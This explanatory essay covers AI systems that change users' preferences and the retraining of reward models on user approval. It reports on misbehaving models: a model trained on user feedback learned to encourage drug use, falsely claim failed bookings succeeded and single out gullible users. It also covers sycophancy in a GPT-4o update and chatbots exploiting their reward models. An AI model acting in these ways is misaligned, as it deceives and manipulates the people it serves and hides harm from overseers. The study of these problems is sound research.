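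## When the AI system changes what people approve of

In the training experiments, researchers decided in advance how preferences would drift, and nothing the language model wrote could change that. But a deployed assistant's answers can change its users, whose ratings may then shape its next version. Carroll and colleagues, who wrote the story of Alice and her diet, built a formal model of this loop to work out which kinds of influence different training objectives would reward.

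### A decision process that includes the person

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Training searches for the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can now change both the world and the person, with probabilities

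P(next state, next θ | current state, current θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action may score well under a person's current preferences and badly under the ones they will have next month. R_θ is whatever the best available reward-learning method would infer about the person in that condition, so it includes biases and passing moods and need not represent their deepest values.

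A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best under all of them, the developer can choose it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward functions count. Treating θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't avoid this decision because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, somebody still has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

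A policy influences someone if it makes their preferences evolve differently from how they would have evolved had the system done nothing. An objective contains an influence incentive if every policy that is best by that objective influences someone in this sense. The definition includes accidental side effects, and calling an effect influence does not imply that it is good or bad.

### Three steps with Bob

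Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. Carroll and colleagues give his score for being shown the content as −100 under his original views and +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. The two scores for doing nothing come from an example in their appendix that they describe as mathematically identical to this one.

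| Bob's preferences | System shows the content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. The later Bob wants to see it always, even if he has lost interest. Over three steps, the two policies they favour have these totals:

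| Who scores the steps | Show every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob scores all three | −300 | +30 |
| Later Bob scores all three | +300 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |

The best policy in the first row is not the best in the second, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The last row shows what happens if the developer adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. The system loses 100 points from his first reaction but gains more than that from his next two combined.

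With only two steps, showing the content would total 0 and doing nothing 20, so influence starts to pay at three steps. (An appendix table in the paper puts the threshold for Bob at two steps, but it gives three for the identical example, and only three fits the payoffs.)

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where there are two possible sets of preferences, effects are predictable and the change can't be reversed. A system that adds up real-time scores has an incentive to cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. The initial loss in score happens only once, while the higher scores continue, so over a long enough period the gains outweigh the loss.

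### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might adopt. The table shows what each would recommend for Bob.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Show, given three steps or more |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Show, even with a single step |
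| Initial | Those he has at the start | Do nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, but the system may not alter how they evolve | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Those he has at that step, with no regard for later steps | Do nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
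| Privileged | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the set |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | All the sets he could come to have | Do nothing |

The case for real-time scoring is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that maximise total clicks come close to scoring this way. A defender could say that converting Bob is worthwhile if the later Bob really values the content at +100. But that assumes one point means the same to both Bobs. If the original Bob could raise his objection to −1,000, the later Bob could raise his approval to match, and there would be no neutral way to settle the dispute.

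Real-time scoring can even favour influence that every version of a person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person originally gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once their preferences are altered, they give 25 and 20, so both versions would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving the person alone totals 15, but influencing them twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the altered person scores both options higher.

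Final scoring assumes that people judge better in hindsight. It gives the system the most freedom to influence them, because their earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues consider this the closest match to standard RLHF for language models, where a rater reads a whole answer and then judges it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides a weakness has already influenced the rater by the time they judge it.

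An AI system scored by people's initial preferences can still change them, though the method may seem safe because the system gains nothing by winning their later approval. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, and his initial preferences favour that. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 per step. Under this scoring, the assistant should keep encouraging him anyway, because only his initial preferences count.

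The natural-shifts objective lets the standard follow the changes a person would have gone through anyway. Those changes aren't necessarily for the better, and using them as the standard means giving up on helping the person do better than they would have alone. The objective also fails Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the ambition still counts. Constrained real-time scoring goes further by forbidding the system to alter how preferences evolve at all. That protects Derek and Bob, but it would rule out most of what a tutor or a therapy chatbot is for. In most of the paper's examples, the system's only option would be to do nothing.

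A myopic system can't plan to change someone to get higher scores later, but it may still change them if the change comes with an immediate gain. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces the reader's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. A longer planning horizon may prevent this, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But longer horizons also allow slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit.

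It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose videos greedily, each time picking the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining a predictor of session watch time on the results of its recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-term planning would have found.

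A developer who is convinced that certain preferences are the right ones can give them priority. These might be a person's preferences after correction for known biases, or what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as in the proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. Such preferences are hard to identify, and pursuing them can still lead the person away from them, as it does if the developer gives priority to Derek's ambition.

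The last objective allows only policies that are unambiguously desirable, meaning that they score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Of these, the developer picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other allowed policy scores higher under some of the reward functions and lower under none. Bob is safe, because even one showing scores 110 points below doing nothing under his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues see the main drawback as excessive caution, since inaction is always allowed and is often the only policy that is. They add that if a system has no unambiguously good actions available, developers should ask whether to build it at all.

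Unanimity can also be too permissive. In an appendix example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three. The policy passes because two units are better than one under every version of his preferences. But Charlie now rates his situation at −5, down from −1, because he is anxious and still short of his target. None of his reward functions penalizes the change in his preferences itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent preferences about such changes, and suggest that a richer model should.

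### Lock-in, and why retraining may not end it

Lock-in occurs when a system keeps people's preferences as they were when it learned them. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits the reward model. The best policy under that model is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he somehow returned to his original views and wanted the content to stop, the system would show it again, and he would be a conspiracy theorist by the next step.

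Lock-in can also prevent changes that ought to happen. Keswani and colleagues mention someone who revises their policy for allocating medical resources to make it more equitable. A system locked to the first policy would continue the unfairness this person had rejected.

Refitting the reward model every few months can correct for ordinary drift. But if the system itself has made Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the developer that showing him the content is worth +100 and leaving him alone is worth −100. The refitted model will then reward what the system is already doing. Giving less weight to old labels, as Son and colleagues do to follow drift, would make this worse, because the labels from before the system changed him would count least.

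Retraining can sometimes help here. In Bob's case, one step without the content is enough to restore his original views, so a developer who paused the system before asking would hear the objection again. A pause would not work if the change were permanent, and it could also keep the developer from hearing a good reason to continue. Diana, from the example with identical payoffs, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired and on the couch, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. If the developer asked her after a pause, she would again say that she doesn't want them.

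### Training against users who approve of the wrong things

The model shows which policy an objective would reward, but not whether today's training methods would find it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, Llama talked with users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained Llama on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

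The experiments used four settings. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that encouraged them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about errors. In a third, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. In the last, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.

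Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme political views. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

They then made all but 2% of the therapy users sensible. The 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to advise the rest appropriately, even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Average user ratings would therefore reveal little of this, and the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

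Safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. In the booking setting, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the model from lying about bookings. But the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

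These results support the claim that models learn to exploit flawed approval in training, but most don't involve changed preferences. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the booking users didn't know what had happened. The smoking setting comes closest to Bob's case. Those users start out undecided, and if they try the harmful thing, they enjoy it and may give the chatbot's later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and the original model had already behaved badly in some of these conversations.

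The experiment also provides little evidence about slow influence. Conversations had one or two exchanges, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. The simulated users followed the same instructions in every round, so the experiment couldn't show whether a population changed by the system would endorse that change when the developer retrained the system.

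No real people took part either, partly because deploying such models would raise ethical problems. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models learned through RLHF to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

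### Evidence from real users

More recent studies with real people test separate parts of this process. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured people's beliefs before and after conversations with a chatbot that was manipulative in some conditions. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o and 15.8 points among the 115 people who talked with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages count changes in either direction, so they include people who moved away from the chatbot's position and people whose answers would have changed anyway. The standardised effects were small, at 0.15 and 0.17. The study suggests that a conversation can shift beliefs, but the researchers didn't train either system on the results.

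*PRISM-X* (2026) found little sign that people's general wishes for AI had changed. In 2023, participants in the PRISM study described how they wanted AI systems to behave. When they were shown their own statements in 2025, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share using language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. This is good evidence against a wholesale change in what people want from AI, but weaker evidence about particular judgements, because it is easy to agree with one's own broad statement, and someone can keep asking for honest answers while gradually coming to accept different answers as honest. By 2025 only 2.1% of participants had never used a language model, so there was almost no comparison group to show how preferences would have developed without one.

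Other researchers have tried to create incentives by describing them in the prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tested several leading models on six tasks, found that restating a goal a model already had barely changed how much it manipulated. The paper distinguishes such statements from incentives built into a task's payoffs, and warns against concluding that incentives in general have no effect. Bob's case concerns what training rewards over many rounds, so a model that ignores a sentence about user satisfaction could still learn to manipulate users if training rewarded their satisfaction.

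### Past selves, future selves and the reluctant poet

Even if an experiment proved that an assistant had changed what its users approve of, developers would still have to decide whether to follow the users' earlier or later views. Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A woman who plans to swim this evening probably wants to do so only if she still feels like it then, so nobody wrongs her by forgetting the plan once she has lost interest. But a young man who wants to be a poet may want to write poetry whether or not he later cares about it, so it is less obvious that his desire stops mattering once he loses it.

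The original Bob's objection is of the second kind, since he wants the system to withhold the content even if he comes to like it. His earlier preference therefore has a stronger claim than a passing whim would. But Derek's ambition is just as unconditional, and honouring it leaves him miserable. The distinction helps identify which past preferences may deserve respect, but it doesn't settle how much a present person should have to suffer for them.

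In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values they hold at different times. One way to apply this to Bob is to have each self that exists under a policy rate all three steps. If the system shows the content every time, the original Bob gives −300 and the later Bob gives +300. If it does nothing, there is only the original Bob, who gives +30. With weight w on the original Bob, the average for showing the content is 300 − 600w, which is higher than 30 whenever w is below 0.45. If each step gets equal weight, the original Bob's weight is one third, so by this rule the system should convert him.

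Someone who finds that result unacceptable can give the original Bob more weight, presumably on the grounds that something was wrong with the way the later Bob acquired his views. The reason can't be that the original Bob came first, since Derek the aspiring poet also came first.

Ammann (2023) opens a series of posts on this problem by arguing, in *1. Premise one*, that people's values are malleable. Ammann defines the legitimacy of a change in values by how it comes about, and leaves aside whether the new values are good. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because a cult uses coercive persuasion and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same taste, yet most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in self-determination, meaning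 how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. On this view, AI developers have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and obstructing legitimate ones.

### Testing the marks of a legitimate change on Bob

Later endorsement is the easiest mark to check, but it does not protect Bob, because he is delighted with his new views. A system trained on approval is also more likely to produce this mark than any other, whatever else it has done. Requiring endorsement in advance would protect Bob, but it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, who objects each time until she is on her feet.

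A clearer test is whether the system misinformed Bob. If the conspiracy content is false, he changed his mind because of false information. The developer can't learn this from Bob's ratings and has to check the claims against the evidence. The test is harder to apply when every item is true. A feed of nothing but accurate crime reports could leave Bob far more frightened of his neighbours than the crime rate justifies.

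Reflection doesn't settle the matter either, because Bob may spend many evenings comparing sources and weighing objections and still see only the sources that the system selected. We would want to know whether he had heard the best case against his new views and, if not, whether hearing it would have changed his mind.

A developer would have to define manipulation before using its absence as a test, even though this seems like the most direct test. The model that Williams and colleagues trained steered undecided users towards smoking by leaving out the drawbacks, which requires no false statement. Bob's system may only put a video on his screen. Some people would call it manipulative to choose the video for its effect on him, while others would call it ordinary recommendation.

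Self-determination initially counts against Bob's change, because he never asked for it. He would at first want to press a button that turned off the content, but he would lose that wish as he changed, so the button would protect him only if he noticed what was happening early enough. The series also applies its criterion to Finley, who had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplied a stream of videos, and finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The ability to stop a change can't be essential to its legitimacy in every case. Having a child changes what people care about, and nobody can reverse it halfway, but few would call the change illegitimate.

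In the usual version of the story, Bob's change involves false content he never asked for, so it fails most of these tests. But each test depends on facts about how the change happened, which are not in his payoffs or in a record of his approval. Diana's case has the same payoffs and the same transitions between states. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her but Bob to be left alone, yet any objective based only on payoffs and transitions must lead to the same policy for both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a correct answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

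### Acceptable help without a theory of the best

Despite this, Carroll and colleagues suggest that an AI assistant might still make acceptable trade-offs without anyone having defined the optimal one. People help friends, pupils and patients whose preferences are changing, generally in ways that others find acceptable, without any agreed theory of what would be best. Societies likewise make collective decisions even though mathematicians have proved that no voting rule can satisfy every reasonable demand.

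This is a sensible aim, and it fits how people judge Diana's trainer, since most would accept one or two nudges but object to twenty. But a friend who nudges Diana can see when she is annoyed, has other things to do, and is one of several people who advise her. A system trained on her reactions may find whatever makes her stop objecting, and it may do this with many people at once. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with a user population in which 2% were vulnerable would probably have seemed acceptable to nearly everyone who talked to it.

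So developers who settle for acceptable help still have to decide who judges whether it is acceptable. If the judges are the system's own long-term users, their approval may result from its influence. Developers can check that approval against the views of people who haven't used the system and against what users said before they started, which the system has had less chance to shape. Neither source is automatically right, since the tired Diana would also vote against her trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that developers will have to either be so cautious that some people go without useful help or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

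## What deployed systems show about retraining on approval

Companies that run AI assistants keep collecting comparisons and refitting their reward models, sometimes every week. In their published accounts, they say they do this because the assistant's answers have changed and the old reward model can't judge the new ones. Their records therefore may not show how long a learned standard lasts before people's values change.

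### Weekly retraining in 2022 and 2023

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. The reward model trained on these choices was least reliable at high scores, because its data contained few answers good enough to earn them, and training pushed the assistant towards those scores. To see the effect, the researchers fitted two reward models to separate halves of the data and used only one of the models to train an assistant. The two models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the assistant higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's particular errors.

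To fix this, the team had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current assistant, added these comparisons to all the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and assistant. They did this roughly once a week for about five weeks. To check that the fresh answers helped, and not just the extra data, they also trained two assistants on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the oldest assistant, and the other was an even mix from old, intermediate and new assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mix.

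The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between the oldest answers but only 67% between the newest. Bai and colleagues suggest that the newer answers were better, so choosing between them was harder. This is a simpler explanation than a drift in people's preferences, which someone might suspect from the two figures alone.

Meta followed a similar schedule for its Llama 2 chat model. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive versions of the model (Touvron and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). It collected new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answer it hasn't seen. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* and found that a reward model was more sensitive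 to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts.

The reason for retraining determines what a developer should do with old data. If people's values have changed, old comparisons mislead and should count for less, as in Son and colleagues' discounting method. If only the model's answers have changed, the old comparisons are still correct, and dropping them loses information. Meta had a related problem with the answers it used for training. The third version of Llama 2's chat model learned only from the best answers of the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions largely solved the problem.

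### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes recent practice in much more detail. The team trained 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the team refitted the reward model as new batches of choices arrived. The table shows how often four successive reward models predicted the annotators' choices in four batches from late 2024.

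| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These annotators read finished conversations. When annotators instead chatted with the characters, reward models predicted only 50–55% of their choices in batches the models hadn't been trained on, which is close to guessing.

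The September model was 15 points less accurate on the October batch than on the September batch, but no less accurate on December's than on October's. If annotators' preferences had been drifting steadily, its accuracy should have kept falling. This pattern makes more sense if each later batch contained kinds of answers the model hadn't seen.

The bottom row is even better evidence against a change in preferences. The December model learned from all four batches without using their dates, and it predicted September's choices at least as well as the September model did. It couldn't have done this if annotators had reversed their preference between two recognisable kinds of answer. However, if each version of the chat model has its own style, the December model could use the text to apply one standard to September's answers and another to December's. Ruling this out would require annotators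 to judge September's answers again in December.

Nie and colleagues attribute the agreement between batches to annotation guidelines that they deliberately kept almost constant. Some of the stability therefore comes from the company's instructions and might not appear in the annotators' own preferences. The company could also change the standard. After version 12 used too many emojis, the team adjusted the guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer.

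Version 12 also shows that regular retraining doesn't prevent a system from exploiting its reward model. On prompts from real users, the reward model rated version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the old or new version, the company's measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

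It could discover this failure because it had an outside measure, users' behavior. But a user may spend longer with a character this week and later regret it, and a seven-day engagement test would count the week as a success.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

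The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the problem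 worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A new signal can have this effect even if the existing ones don't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training favours flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

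OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

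Users' immediate approval therefore conflicted with the judgement of testers who had examined the model more carefully. The testers and the users were different people, and OpenAI doesn't report asking the A/B users for their views again later, so this isn't a clean comparison of a person's first reaction with their later view. Users also didn't all come to agree with the company. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes posts from users who blamed ChatGPT's constant validation for isolating people or said they could no longer tell what was real. Others valued the validation, including one who wrote as a mental health professional.

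The episode could have happened without any change in users' values. A reward model can accurately predict who will click thumbs-up and still train the assistant to flatter people. More recent clicks would only have improved those predictions. OpenAI corrected the assistant based on a judgement about how it ought to behave, which the company made partly by reference to its written specification.

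In a shorter post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but not with an assistant that wins lasting approval by changing what its users want, because a longer horizon can strengthen the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe.

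The failure clearly happened, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Outsiders also can't be sure how new that signal was. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who considers it risky to include thumbs data at all and understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on it. But OpenAI's shorter post describes thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how it trains its models.

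### Training an assistant to earn hearts

An experiment at Meta did isolate a signal of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can give the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety the same in all three and varied only the weight on hearts.

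| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. According to the paper's introduction, the method raised hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall. The gain in hearts is also small in absolute terms. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

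The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also started saying goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes ended a conversation for no reason, and it repeated its farewell at every turn if the user typed something unclear. Han and colleagues found the cause in their training data. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model had learned a real pattern in when people click hearts, but it was a mistake to treat each click as a rating of the reply.

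The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. But people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely to do both, so this doesn't show that winning more hearts would make anyone return. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

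Buttons and reactions also record the opinions of an unusual minority. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback and that these users' opinions are often extreme. Users' follow-up messages are a more common signal, and often a less favourable one. In a dataset of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4 found signs of dissatisfaction, such as a user correcting the reply, in 12% and signs of satisfaction in only 5%. Counting only heart reactions would miss most of these complaints.

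Nie and colleagues were more cautious with users' reactions, which they found noisy even after filtering, and took their main reward from trained annotators. They tried five kinds of user behaviour and kept two, the thumbs-up and whether the person continued the conversation. They used these only to help select training examples.

### Approval of less accurate answers

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measures how people respond to controlled levels of sycophancy. The researchers instructed a model to be anything from objective to strongly sycophantic, and pressed it to change its answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Under this pressure, the model was right 81.9% of the time when told to be objective, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic. The 22-point gap between the first two suggests that many of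 the model's errors without special instruction came from giving way to pressure, since an instruction alone was enough to avoid them.

In two large studies, users rated the sycophantic versions higher than the objective one for respect and satisfaction. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the less accurate assistant. But the accuracy figures come from the benchmark, not from the users' conversations, which were about everyday tasks. In those tasks, the researchers detected no difference in the quality of people's finished writing or in how often they changed their opinions. The users may have had little reason to rate the sycophantic versions lower, because the flattery did them no harm they could notice.

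*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for disempowerment potential, the risk that relying on the assistant will distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. This held for every type of disempowerment in the study.

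We would expect this pattern if users of deployed systems sometimes approve of replies that don't serve their interests, but it has other possible explanations. The users rated whole conversations, so a thumbs-up may have been for something else in the exchange. People who confide in an assistant may also give higher ratings whatever it tells them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a reply without the problem.

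Paid raters can also approve of answers that don't help them. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. Clicking the links would have revealed the problem, so these raters needed only more time or a reason to check, not better values.

### Whether raters' standards are changing

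People who use AI systems every day may come to expect more of them, or may get used to a style that would once have annoyed them. The developers' papers contain only hints of this. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers' choices showed smaller differences in quality between their earlier models than a previous experiment had. They suggest that the workers' expectations may have changed, because most had recently been using better models. But the researchers had also changed how the models generated text, and the pool of workers was different, so any of the three could be responsible.

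Emoji use in Meta's character model may be another case. It rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 produced one of the largest gains in engagement, but version 12 produced a loss. Users may have liked the emojis at first and then tired of them. But version 12 had also overfitted its reward model, and Nie and colleagues didn't test whether the novelty had worn off.

Ordinary preference data would hide some changes in raters' standards, even large ones. If a rater becomes equally stricter about every answer, their choices between pairs stay the same, so the reward model doesn't reflect the change. They would give fewer thumbs-up, but that could also happen because the answers got worse.

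Companies may have data that could settle the matter, but outsiders can rarely examine it. Lambert notes that contracts with labelling firms often restrict what a developer can publish, and that companies usually keep their detailed instructions to labellers private. He says the link between preference data and a model's behaviour is largely unaudited.

The test would not be difficult. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of Llama 2 preference data to check its reward models. A developer could show old pairs like these to the same annotators after they had used newer systems for a year. Without seeing their earlier choices, the annotators would choose between the answers again and also score each one separately. If their choices changed more than they do when annotators repeat comparisons within a week, their preferences would probably have drifted. If their choices stayed the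 same but every score fell, they would have become stricter. The developer would still need a comparison group to attribute either change to AI use.

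## The argument that a standard defined by approval cannot guide conduct

Suppose a developer repeated year-old comparisons with the same annotators and found that they now preferred shorter answers. Someone would still have to decide whether their judgement had improved. Under a standard defined by approval, an act is good because, and only because, people approve of it. Approval made the long answers good last year and makes the short ones good now, so neither judgement can be mistaken. Philosophers have objected to standards of this kind since Plato.

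### Two problems in the *Euthyphro*

In Plato's *Euthyphro* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had tied up a labourer who killed a slave in a drunken rage, thrown him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what to do. The labourer died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro is certain that the prosecution is holy, so Socrates asks him what makes an act holy. Socrates wants a single feature he can use as a model for judging any act, whoever does it. Euthyphro answers that the holy is whatever is dear to the gods.

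Socrates first points out that the gods quarrel (7b–8a). People can settle disagreements about number, size or weight by calculating, measuring or weighing. The disagreements that make them enemies are about right and wrong, and if the gods fight, they must fight about the same things. Some gods therefore love an act that others hate, which makes it both holy and unholy. Zeus, who put his own father Cronus in chains, might be pleased by the prosecution, while Cronus might hate it. The standard is unstable because the approvals that are supposed to set it conflict. Plato's gods disagree with one another at a single time, but one rater can create the same conflict by picking A in January and B in July.

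Socrates then suggests amending the definition so that the holy is what all the gods love and the unholy is what they all hate (9d–e). This removes the contradiction, but an act that divides the gods is now neither holy nor unholy, or else both. A developer who kept only the comparisons on which every rater agreed would get a similar result. The standard would be consistent, but it would not cover disputed cases, where people most need a standard.

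Socrates' other argument would work even if all the gods always loved the same acts (10a–11b). He asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the reverse. In the same way, a thing is god-loved because the gods love it. But Euthyphro agrees that the gods love holy acts because they are holy. The love explains why the acts are god-loved, and the holiness explains the love, so being holy and being god-loved can't be the same property. Socrates complains that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holiness without telling him what holiness is. The problem of explanation is that someone's approval of a thing doesn't explain why it is worth approving of.

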